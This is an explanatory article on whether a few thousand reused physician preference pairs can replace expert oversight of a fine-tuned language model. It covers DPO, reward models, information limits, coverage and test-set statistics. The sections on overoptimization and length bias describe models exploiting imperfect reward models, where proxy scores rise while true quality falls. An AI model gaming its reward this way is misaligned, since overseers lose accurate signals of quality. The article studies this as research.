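# Can a small, reused set of expert preferences replace expert oversight of an AI model?

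## What a small expert preference set is, and what domain oversight does

A large language model learns to predict what comes next in a text by training on a very large body of text. Developers usually fine-tune the model before using it, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset chosen to shape how it answers. One common kind of fine-tuning data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response an annotator preferred. A set of these pairs is an expert preference set if the annotators are qualified in a field such as medicine or law, and it counts as small if it has roughly 1,000 to 10,000 pairs.

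Suppose a small developer wants a model that answers patients' questions. It already has 3,000 preference pairs that physicians labeled for an assistant that drafted answers for hospital staff. The developer downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone may copy and change), trains it on the pairs over a weekend, and announces that it is aligned with physician judgment. The elements of this example are common. In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) tuned two open-weight models on fewer than 5,000 examples per task, using a single graphics processor. For one task, sorting patients' messages, one physician supplied all the labels.

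Whether the physicians' past choices can replace physicians depends on what those choices record and what physicians do when they oversee a system. Most of the good evidence on both points comes from medicine, so applying it to law or engineering takes some care.

### From an expert's choice to a changed model

The work starts with prompts, which here are questions that patients or staff might ask. Models usually write the responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) takes both responses from the model that the developer is about to train. Other projects use more than one model. *AMIE*, Google's research system for medical conversation, learned partly from pairs that contained one of its own replies and one from another Google model (*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, 2025). *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), OpenAI's guide for developers,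 has one model write a warm reply and a curt reply to each customer question, so the developer knows in advance which style is preferred.

A person then chooses the response they prefer. Some interfaces also let annotators mark how strongly they prefer it, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers often reduce this to a plain choice before training. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative. A physician who sees two drug doses, both too high, will pick the lower one, and the data will record it as the preferred answer.

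Training often has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate the preferred responses. Preference training then uses the rejected responses as well. The developer tests the trained model on pairs held back from training. OpenAI's guide uses 80 percent of the pairs for training and splits the rest between validation and testing. The developer may count how often the model ranks the two responses in a pair as the annotators did, or have a second language model (an LLM judge) grade fresh answers. In both cases the held-back prompts come from the same pool as the training prompts, so if the pool contains no questions from pregnant patients, even a perfect test score doesn't measure how the model answers them.

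### How a choice becomes a number

Preference training needs a rule that connects choices to scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each response has a hidden score $r$ and that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

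The chance is 50 percent when the scores are equal, 73 percent when they differ by 1, and 95 percent when they differ by 3. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change the chance, so the scale has no fixed zero point and no score that means an answer is safe to send to a patient.

A reward model is a language model that a developer has refitted to output such a score. The developer trains it by minimizing this loss over all the pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen response to prompt $x$ and $y_r$ the rejected one:

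$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is small when the reward model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one, and large when it ranks them the wrong way round. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 point higher, 0.69 when the two tie, and 1.31 when the chosen response scores 1 point lower. It never reaches zero, so with a single label per pair, training can always lower it by widening the gap, even on a pair where a quarter of physicians would have chosen the other response.

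### The limit on how far training moves the model

Once the reward model exists, the developer trains the language model to produce responses that score well. Left without a limit, this tends to go wrong, because the reward model is a reliable guide only near the kind of responses it learned from. Rafailov and colleagues add a second danger, that the model collapses onto a few high-scoring answers. So the standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

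$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Here $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities.

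Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. If the starting model gave the first answer half the time and the trained model gives it 90 percent of the time, the divergence is about 0.37. If the starting model gave that answer only 1 percent of the time, the same 90 percent produces a divergence of about 3.8, about ten times as much. Strengthening a habit the model already has therefore adds much less divergence than installing one it hardly had. The setting $\beta$ determines how heavily divergence counts against the score.

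The penalty also tends to preserve behavior that the pairs do not cover, good or bad. If the downloaded model handles drug interactions poorly and no pair concerns them, this objective does not directly push it to improve.

### Training without a separate reward model

Our small developer would probably use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced to avoid both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They begin from a known result: the model that best satisfies the objective above gives each response its old probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned round, this expresses the score in terms of probabilities: $r$ equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so that term cancels when one score is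 subtracted from the other. What remains can go straight into the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

The first fraction measures how much more likely the chosen response has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected response. The loss falls as the first fraction increases relative to the second. Updates are larger for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

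This requires only a small change to the probability of each token (a word or a piece of one). With $\beta = 0.1$, the value in OpenAI's demonstration, an implied score gap of 1 requires the odds between the two responses to shift by a factor of about 22,000. A language model builds a response token by token, so if both responses are 200 tokens long, it can make that shift by raising each token's probability by 2.5 percent in one response and lowering it by 2.5 percent in the other.

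DPO trains only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so the probability of both can fall. Lambert notes that this often happens, with the rejected response's probability falling faster. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to responses that the preference pairs don't cover, but the practical effect is not well understood.

### Three things that "reuse" can mean

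A developer with few pairs will want to get more out of them, and there are three quite different ways to do so.

One way to reuse a preference set is to train on the same pairs repeatedly. According to Lambert, common practice with reward models is a single pass through the data, because further passes risk overfitting, in which the model memorizes its examples and stops getting better at new ones. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) had enough data to follow this practice, training on 15 million pairs drawn from votes on a public forum without repeating any. With 3,000 pairs in batches of eight, one pass gives only 375 updates, which makes further passes tempting. OpenAI's demonstration makes two passes through 400 training pairs.

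Old preference pairs may also fail to correct a new model's mistakes. DPO adjusts only the responses in the file, so if the new model would never have written either response in a pair, its own mistakes go uncorrected. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that developers would like to reuse public preference sets, and suggest first training the new model to imitate the preferred responses, so that it starts closer to the model that wrote them. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of these methods, warns that DPO can perform badly when the pairs don't match what the model would write, and that reinforcement learning suffers less because it scores fresh responses from the model itself.

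*CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual training, measured the effect by tuning a 9-billion-parameter model on pairs generated by a different model. Performance improved by at most 1.7 points and often stayed flat or fell slightly, whereas pairs from the model's own responses improved it in 10 of 14 settings. However, Lambert describes two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, whose developers took every chosen response from one large outside model and every rejected response from a small one, on the theory that the contrast within a pair matters more than which model wrote the responses.

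Finally, a developer can reuse pairs collected for another purpose. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) filtered 7,034 medical questions out of about 100,000 general-purpose comparisons, most of them labeled by ordinary users. They then had three physicians relabel each pair. The physicians' choices matched the users' labels only 60 to 64 percent of the time. If the researchers had kept the old labels, they would have trained against a physician's choice on more than a third of the pairs.

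The imagined developer kept its labels, which came from physicians choosing answers for hospital staff. A terse answer full of abbreviations may deserve to be preferred for staff but rejected for a patient. The developer's project involves a new model, a new purpose, and quite possibly several passes.

### What a rubric records that a pair leaves out

Suppose a patient writes about chest pain. Response A tells the patient to call an ambulance but misstates a drug dose. Response B gets the dose right but suggests an appointment next week. A physician prefers A, and the preference pair records only that. A rubric, which is a list of checkable criteria that experts write or approve, would record how each response did on each criterion, such as whether it advises emergency care (only A does) and whether it states the dose correctly (only B does). If the criteria are weighted, the preference can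 be derived from the rubric, but not the reverse. A rubric can also show that both responses were unacceptable, which a preference pair can't.

In *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) study models that read medical images. They argue that DPO compresses the comparison into one number per response, which cannot represent which words carry the clinical meaning. They still use pairs of responses, but they edit the model's own output so that the two responses differ only in the clinically decisive words.

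Lyu and colleagues turned preference pairs into rubrics. For each pair, a language model drafted 7 to 20 criteria from the question, the two responses and the physicians' majority choice. One physician corrected the draft and a second audited the corrections, and both had to agree before it was final. Three quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round. This process takes more expert work per question than choosing the better answer, and a grader who follows a rubric strictly will overlook any fault it doesn't list.

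### What overseers do

Domain oversight is the continuing work of qualified people who answer for how a system behaves in their field. It has four functions.

The first job of domain oversight is to set the standard for a good answer. For instance, somebody has to decide whether the model should name a dose to an anonymous patient at all, and decide again when clinical guidelines change.

Overseers must also check that the standard has been worked out for the range of situations the system will meet. The scheme that Lyu and colleagues drew up with physicians gives some idea of the size of this job. It sorts medical questions by three levels of urgency, three of uncertainty, two of user expertise and 21 types of task, which makes 378 combinations. If 3,000 pairs were spread evenly, each combination would have about eight. Some combinations rarely occur in real questions, but the rare ones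 include emergencies.

Domain oversight also catches errors in cases nobody foresaw. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who corrects a mistake in an AI-generated report on a particular patient. This happens after release, one output at a time, and requires someone who can recognize the mistake without having seen a similar one in the training data.

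The last function is revising or stopping the system. In Gaube and colleagues' framework, developers retrain or redesign the system when they see its performance drift across many cases, and a hospital's compliance officer can order retraining based on patients' reports. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarizes Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as requiring that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override its output and stop it.

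Definitions of human oversight differ in how much of this they include. Gaube and colleagues count retraining as a form of intervention. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight more narrowly and treats performance monitoring and engineering decisions as separate duties. It also sets stricter requirements for the overseer, who needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and the right intentions.

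### The case for the small set, and the case against

The argument for the small set relies on the knowledge already in the downloaded model. Rafailov and colleagues describe the task as selecting the desired behavior from a model's very wide knowledge and abilities. On that view, the 3,000 pairs do not have to teach the model medicine. Physicians only have to choose, from answers the model can already produce, the ones they would want a patient to read. Judging between two answers is also easier than writing a good one.

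A small expert preference set is also cheap. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs roughly $1 to $10 or more, and Lyu and colleagues paid 111 physicians a total of about $15,000 for 7,034 examples with full rubrics. The trained model then applies the same learned preferences to every question at any hour. Human overseers are not as consistent or as available. Gaube and colleagues concede that overseers miss errors and introduce their own biases, and that badly designed oversight can give only an illusion of control.

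Small preference sets do change a model's behavior. When Savage and colleagues trained a model on 1,300 messages to decide whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply, its F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that counts both misses and false alarms) rose from 0.55 to 0.74. Nearly all of the gain came from the preference stage. Google's developers also needed relatively few human ratings for *AMIE*, whose reward-model data included 470 dialogue comparisons rated by humans and 2,184 rated by a language model.

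A critic could accept all these results and still object that they show less than the announcement claims. Savage and colleagues excluded ambiguous messages from their data, which are arguably the ones that most need a physician. OpenAI's guide recommends DPO for things like tone and politeness but advises against it for learning completely new tasks. In *MedLLM* (2026), a study of a very small medical model, DPO sharply widened the gap between right and wrong answers that the model could already tell apart, but barely changed its accuracy.

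An expert's label may also depend less on expertise than one would expect. When doctors compared answers to medical questions from Reddit for *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (2025), the models handled the questions so easily that the doctors chose largely by personal taste. On the harder mix of questions that Lyu and colleagues used, all three physicians agreed on only 55 percent of pairs.

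Good test scores may not show which model experts prefer. In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026), blinded specialists picked the answer from the model with the best automatic scores as the best in 26 percent of reviews, against 51 percent for a model trained by imitation alone. Only two specialists took part and they agreed poorly with each other, so the result is tentative grounds for caution. The high-scoring model had also learned from automatic rewards, not from preference pairs.

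The critic's main objection, however, is that the physicians finished their work before any patient used the model. If a regulator withdraws a drug next month, the preference set will still favor the answers that recommended it. The developer can collect new pairs whenever something goes wrong, but someone qualified still has to notice the problem, decide what the right answer would have been, and have the authority to pull the model in the meantime. Having the 3,000 pairs does not ensure that such a person is in place. How much that person's absence matters is an empirical question that depends on how often such cases arise and how well the model handles them unaided.

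## Theory: how much judgment a few thousand comparisons can carry

Some limits on what 3,000 preference pairs can do follow from simple arithmetic and apply in any field, however good the experts are. Others come from mathematical models of preference training, which depend on stronger assumptions.

### One bit per label

A preference label has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information. The imagined developer's 3,000 labels therefore carry at most 3,000 bits, or 375 bytes, about the size of three sentences of plain text. Predictable labels carry less. If someone could guess the physician's choice nine times out of ten by picking the longer response, each label would add about 0.47 bits, and the whole set would add about 1,400 bits.

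*LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines of fine-tuning that uses less compute, applies the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. In one experiment, a model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 math problems and received a grade for each answer. At one bit per grade, the whole run could convey at most about 320,000 bits. Training a model to imitate text conveys far more, because every token carries information.

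The developer's file does contain a lot of text, 1.2 million tokens if each response in the 3,000 pairs is 200 tokens long. Nearly all the medical information in the file is in those responses, which the physicians usually didn't write, and their choices can't correct a mistake that both responses in a pair share. Experiments with DPO are consistent with this, since much of the result depends on the quality of the chosen responses.

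A label can also take a full bit to record and still convey nothing about quality. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes pairs that are hard to judge because the responses are about equally good from pairs that are hard because the difference is hidden. For example, if one of two fluent answers overlooks a drug interaction, a hurried physician who misses the error will choose more or less at random. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing a response equal its true advantage in quality multiplied by the annotator's attention, plus any default leaning, such as a taste for longer answers. With no attention and no leaning, the label is random, and Bradley-Terry training treats the resulting even split as a sign of equal quality. If attention is low and falls to a tenth of its level, the developer needs about a hundred times as many labels to learn which response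 is better.

Still, 375 bytes can change a model a great deal. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school math problems from 76 to 91 percent by training only 13 numbers (26 bytes). Finding them took much more grading than their size suggests, about 90,000 graded answers (7,500 problems, covered three times, with four answers each).

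Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, went further and assigned rewards at random. One partly trained model gained an average of 4.5 percentage points over 16 runs, and in its best run rose from 13.5 to 80 percent on synthetic math problems. Choosing the best of 16 runs takes at most four bits of information. An earlier version of the same model, trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, never finished above 9.5 percent.

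So a few bits can bring out an ability that a model already has, as defenders of small preference sets claim. But 3,000 bits can't hold much medical knowledge that the model lacks. The random-reward result also means that a better score after training doesn't prove that the physicians' choices produced the improvement. A developer could check by training a second copy on the same pairs with the labels shuffled.

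### Overoptimization

A reward model only estimates what the physicians wanted. Overoptimization means training so hard against an imperfect reward model that true quality levels off or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this with GPT-3 models. Its exact numbers are out of date, but researchers still use its method.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labelers, because human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements planned. The paper treated this model's scores, called gold scores, as true quality. The model labeled 100,000 pairs, and other reward models, the proxies, were trained on those labels. A language model was then optimized against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which means generating $n$ answers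 and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

The proxy's score kept rising as they optimized harder, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold gain followed this curve, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

The gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at $d = a/b$. More training pairs gave better gold scores and less overoptimization. One cause of overoptimization is that a proxy learns shortcuts. If longer answers were better in the training pairs, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

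Gao and colleagues also found that training a reward model on the same pairs four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, whereas training once on four times as many pairs improved it substantially. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models did barely better than chance. That threshold may not apply to current models, which learn much more in pretraining.

Their results also give some reason to keep collecting labels. If the developer splits the same amount of optimization into $k$ rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh labels in each, their formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain proportional to $\log k$. They derived this under simplifying assumptions and did not test it. A more basic reason is that the developer sees only the reward model's score, which keeps rising after true quality has peaked, so finding the peak takes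 new expert judgments.

### A ceiling on the gain

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the gain depends on the number of pairs. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives such a rule from a very simple model.

Imagine a huge pool of possible responses. Each has a true quality score, drawn independently from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For any given prompt, each response has the same chance $p$ of being relevant. The developer has $M$ labeled pairs, and whoever picked the pairs knew neither the scores nor the prompts that would come later. The starting model picks a response without regard to quality, so it averages $\mu$. The trained model can use the labels, but its average KL divergence from the starting model may not exceed $K$. Its average gain over $\mu$ then obeys this bound, with natural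 logarithms:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The smaller of the two quantities in braces determines the bound, and the proof handles them separately. For $K$, a standard inequality limits how far a change in probabilities can shift an average. It implies that the gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$, and minimizing this over $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

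For the data, the proof begins by counting. $M$ pairs contain at most 2$M$ different responses, of which at most 2$pM$ on average are relevant to a new prompt. The labels reveal nothing about responses outside the set, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The trained model therefore can't beat someone who knows the exact score of every relevant response in the set and picks the best one, or settles for an average response if none is better. Call that person's gain $Z$. The exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials, and for a bell curve each term averages $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. This gives

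$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \le (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ shows that the mean of $Z$ is at most $\log(1+2pM)/t + t\sigma^2/2$. Minimizing this over $t$ gives the second half of the bound. The argument doesn't depend on how the developer uses the labels, so it covers DPO as well as reward models.

If $K$ is large enough not to matter, the ceiling depends only on $p$ and $M$:

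| Chance that a response is relevant ($p$) | Pairs ($M$) | Relevant responses in the set, on average ($2pM$) | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3,000 | 60 | 2.9σ |
| 0.01 | 300,000 | 6,000 | 4.2σ |
| 0.0001 | 3,000 | 0.6 | 1.0σ |
| 0.0001 | 300,000 | 60 | 2.9σ |

With 3,000 relevant pairs, the ceiling is an answer 2.9σ above average, which is better than about 998 in 1,000 of the model's ordinary answers. Collecting a hundred times as many pairs would raise that ceiling by less than 50% and, at $10 a label, cost nearly $3 million more. This supports using the small set, as far as average quality is concerned.

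However, $p$ matters as much as $M$, because the formula depends only on their product. If pairs that physicians labeled for hospital staff are a hundredth as relevant to patients' questions, 3,000 of them count as 30. The formula's estimate of the gain is also too high in such cases. With an average of 0.6 relevant responses per prompt, about 55 percent of prompts have none, and a more direct calculation in the same model puts the gain at no more than about 0.24σ.

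The bound also indicates how far to train. At $p = 0.01$, the ceiling for 3,000 pairs stops rising once divergence reaches about 4, which is roughly what it takes to raise an answer's probability from 1 to 90 percent. At $p = 0.0001$, it stops rising at about 0.5, so the developer should change the model very little.

These are ceilings, and a real developer may fall far short of them. Aouad and colleagues prove that a developer can come within a constant factor of the ceiling by picking about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and comparing each with every other. But the proof requires $p\sqrt{2M}$ to be at least 4, which at $p = 0.01$ means at least 80,000 pairs, so their theory gives no guarantee for 3,000.

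### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction that the gain grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold scorer. They took 1,000 prompts from a public site where people compare chatbots and had a 4-billion-parameter model write 600 responses to each, which made 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. Each proxy then chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and the gold model scored its choices.

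With noiseless labels, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the best gain at each dataset size, while a straight line in $M$ explained only 57 percent for the smallest proxy. When the researchers added random noise that flipped about a third of the labels, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve explained 95 or 96 percent, and a curve based on $\log M$ fitted about equally well. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that gains grow very slowly than that they follow $\sqrt{\log M}$ exactly.

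It also differs from the developer's situation. It used no human labels, and the researchers found the best gain at each size using the gold scores, which a developer doesn't have. They increased the number of pairs by adding prompts, so 3,000 pairs covered only 10 prompts. A physician-labeled set might have a different question for every pair and carry over to new questions much better. The researchers also did not measure $p$, which they describe as a stylized quantity, so the values in the table above are only illustrations.

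### Coverage

A single number $p$ treats every response as equally likely to be relevant, but real preference sets are good on some situations and empty on others. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, allow for this. They describe each response by $D$ features and assume that its true reward is a weighted sum of them. Training then amounts to estimating the weights, and a pair helps with a feature's weight only if the two responses differ in that feature. Leaving out constants, they show that a cautious method falls short of the best possible behavior by at most

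$$\sqrt{\frac{D+\log(1/\delta)}{M}}\;\times\;\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\phi^{*}\big\|$$

Here $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails, $\phi^{*}$ holds the average features of the best responses, and $\Sigma$ summarizes how the two responses in each pair differ. The coverage condition requires the factor on the right to be reasonably small, and it is when the pairs vary in the features that good answers depend on.

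Suppose only 1 percent of pairs differ in one feature, such as whether the answer takes pregnancy into account. In the simplest case, where features vary independently, that feature makes the error 10 times larger, as if the developer had 30 pairs instead of 3,000. If no pair differs in that feature, adding more pairs that also don't differ in it won't help.

Poor coverage can also misdirect training. A type of response that annotators seldom compared may get a high score by luck, and training a model to maximize the score will then favor that type. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four possible responses in which the standard method loses at least 0.1 in reward on average, however many comparisons it has. Their cautious method scores each response at the low end of the range consistent with the data, and its loss shrinks as the number of comparisons grows.

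They see the KL penalty, which penalizes moving away from the starting model, as a practical way to get similar caution. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, however, it did no more than stopping early would have.

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) developed a measure of coverage called connectivity and applied it to real data. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public preference sets and tested them all on prompts from one of the four. The model trained on pairs from that same set ranked 82 percent of test pairs correctly. Two sets that concentrate on safety had low connectivity to the test prompts, and their models ranked 74 and 75 percent correctly. Connectivity didn't fully predict accuracy, since the model trained on the set with the highest connectivity reached only 78 percent.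 The sets also differed in who labeled them, so coverage may not explain the whole gap. Still, the experiment directly measures how much accuracy a developer can lose by reusing pairs collected for another purpose.

### Rare cases

Suppose the 3,000 prompts are a random sample of the questions patients ask. Take some presentation, meaning a particular combination of symptoms and circumstances, that occurs in a fraction $f$ of questions. The chance that the set contains no example of it is

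$$(1-f)^{3000} \approx e^{-3000f}$$

The chance that 3,000 questions include no example of a presentation is 5 percent if it occurs once in 1,000 questions, and 74 percent if it occurs once in 10,000. Training on the pairs five times changes neither figure, because each pass repeats the same 3,000 questions. The developer would need about 30,000 pairs for a 95 percent chance of including at least one example of the rarer presentation.

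Rare presentations can be common as a group because there are many of them. If 500 of them each make up one question in 10,000, they account for 5 percent of all questions, and the set will probably have no example of about 370 of them. A service that answers 10,000 questions a day would get about 370 questions a day on presentations missing from the set.

No physician has checked what the model does with those 370 presentations, so the developer is relying on it to generalize from the examples in the small set. It may well do so correctly in most cases. A defender of the small set can argue that the model read about most of these conditions in its original training, and that a learned preference for urging emergency care may carry over from one emergency to another.

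A developer can improve these odds by asking physicians to write questions about rare emergencies instead of sampling questions at random. Someone qualified then has to decide which rare cases to include, and that decision is part of domain oversight.

### What 300 test cases can show

If the developer follows the split in OpenAI's guide, 300 of the 3,000 pairs are left for the final test. Suppose a physician reads the model's answers to those 300 prompts and finds no serious error. If the true error rate were 1 in 100, this would still happen about 5 percent of the time, so by the usual 95 percent standard the test rules out only rates above about 1 in 100. At 10,000 questions a day, the model could still make nearly 100 serious errors daily. A model with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass the same test 74 percent of the time. Ruling out rates above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases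 without an error, even if the test questions resemble real ones and the physician misses nothing.

Repeated testing on the same cases makes the results look better than they are. Suppose the developer trains 20 versions of the model, each of which would agree with physicians on 70 percent of new pairs. On 300 test pairs, each version's score has a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points. If the versions make independent errors, the best of them will score about 75 percent on average, and the developer will report a 5-point improvement that doesn't exist. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

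This is the same problem as overoptimization, with the test score as the imperfect proxy. Aouad and colleagues trace the $\sqrt{K}$ in their bound to earlier work on this kind of selection bias. The remedy is to use one set of pairs to select a version and another to measure the selected one once. That is harder with a reused set, because earlier projects may have used the same pairs to choose their models and settings.

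### One true reward, and average harm

Aouad et al. and Zhu et al. both assume that all the labels reflect one true reward. Experts often disagree, which breaks that assumption, but uneven attention can break it too. In an example from Xing, response A is best, B is second and C is worst. Annotators prefer A to both B and C 60 percent of the time, and prefer B to C, where the difference is easy to see, 88 percent of the time. The majority picks the better response in every pair, yet the fitted Bradley-Terry scores put B above A.

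The practical effect of this is unclear. Xing analyzed about 15,000 votes from a public chatbot comparison site and found more circular preferences than chance would explain, but forcing the votes into a single score lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison. A small average loss could still hide larger errors on the pairs where the difference is hardest to see. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out a related problem, where a labeler picks a response that only appears to be what they want.

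The theory also measures success by average quality, which can rise even when some answers do serious harm. Suppose training improves 9,999 answers in 10,000 by half a standard deviation and makes the remaining one lethal. The average still rises unless the lethal answer is scored at least about 5,000 standard deviations below normal. On the bell curve that Aouad and colleagues assume, an answer that bad essentially never occurs, so their bound on the average gain does not limit how often a real model would give one.

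## Experiments on the number of preference pairs in general-purpose training

If the theory is roughly right, collecting a hundred times as many preference pairs should bring only a modest improvement. Several research groups have tested this by varying the amount of data. Their labels came from forum users, hired annotators or language models, and none of the labelers needed a professional qualification, so the experiments are better evidence about quantity than about expertise.

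### Fifteen million forum votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues trained reward models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on votes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each question they picked two answers with different vote totals and treated the one with more votes as preferred. Throughout training, they measured the models' loss on 12 sets of test pairs from other sources.

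Some test pairs contain a planted flaw, such as a factual error inserted into a good response, or a polished response that misses the question. On these the loss followed a power law at every model size, which means that each doubling of the data cut it by about the same percentage. (The square-root-of-log law concerns the quality of the model's answers, so the two results don't conflict.)

Other test pairs contained a right answer and a wrong one, in subjects such as math, code and science. With more training data, the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six of these test sets. The 7-billion model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the smallest model improved on none.

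The remaining tests use preferences between responses. The loss on these tests soon leveled off or even rose, whether the preferences came from the public, trained annotators or GPT-4.

Wang and colleagues suspect that style explains part of this. Early in training, the reward model ranked 82 percent of pairs correctly when the more popular answer was the longer one, but only 57 percent when it was the shorter one. The first figure then stayed about the same, while the second rose with the logarithm of the number of pairs. The model thus learned almost immediately that longer answers tend to win, but needed millions of pairs to learn when they don't. As it relied less on length, it agreed less with judges who like long answers. Correcting for length and formatting removed some of the conflict, but more data still brought no clear improvement, and the researchers leave the question open.

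A reward model trained on 3,000 pairs may therefore learn mostly about length. The developer could reduce this problem by asking physicians to compare responses of similar length.

The source of the votes also mattered a great deal. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 pairs from a single forum scored 77 percent on one general benchmark when the pairs came from Stack Exchange, 66 percent when they came from Quora and 60 percent when they came from Reddit. A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board scored 75 percent. This is encouraging for reusing pairs for another purpose, because votes on math answers carried over to quite different questions.

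### What the forum votes add to a smaller set

Wang and colleagues next fine-tuned the forum-trained model on three smaller datasets: about 7,000 pairs from trained annotators, 100,000 from the public UltraFeedback dataset, and 800,000 from a large public collection. They describe all three as human preference data, but GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same base model without the forum stage. The table shows the average change in the largest model's accuracy due to the forum stage, in percentage points.

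| Kind of test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right against wrong answers (8 tests) | +5.2 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| Planted flaws (3 tests) | +3.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Human or AI taste (3 tests) | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Safety (4 tests) | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The forum stage helps most after the smallest general-purpose set, because that set leaves the model with the most to learn. Without the forum stage, average accuracy on the eight right-against-wrong tests was 69.7 percent after 7,000 pairs, 72.2 percent after 100,000 and 78.1 percent after 800,000. Adding the forum stage to the 7,000 pairs raised accuracy to 74.9 percent, which is higher than with 100,000 pairs alone but lower than with 800,000 alone.

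The three datasets also differ in content and labeling, so size can't explain all of the differences in results. On one test of harmlessness, accuracy was 69 percent after training on the 7,000 pairs and 60 percent after training on the 800,000.

This gives the imagined developer a reason to start from a reward model already trained on general preferences, although forum users would then shape more of the final behavior and physicians less.

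### Why pooled data did not beat checked data

Adding pairs can also fail to improve a reward model. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. In a test on an early version of this pool, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a much smaller starting set did not improve the reward model, whereas adding checked pairs improved it steadily.

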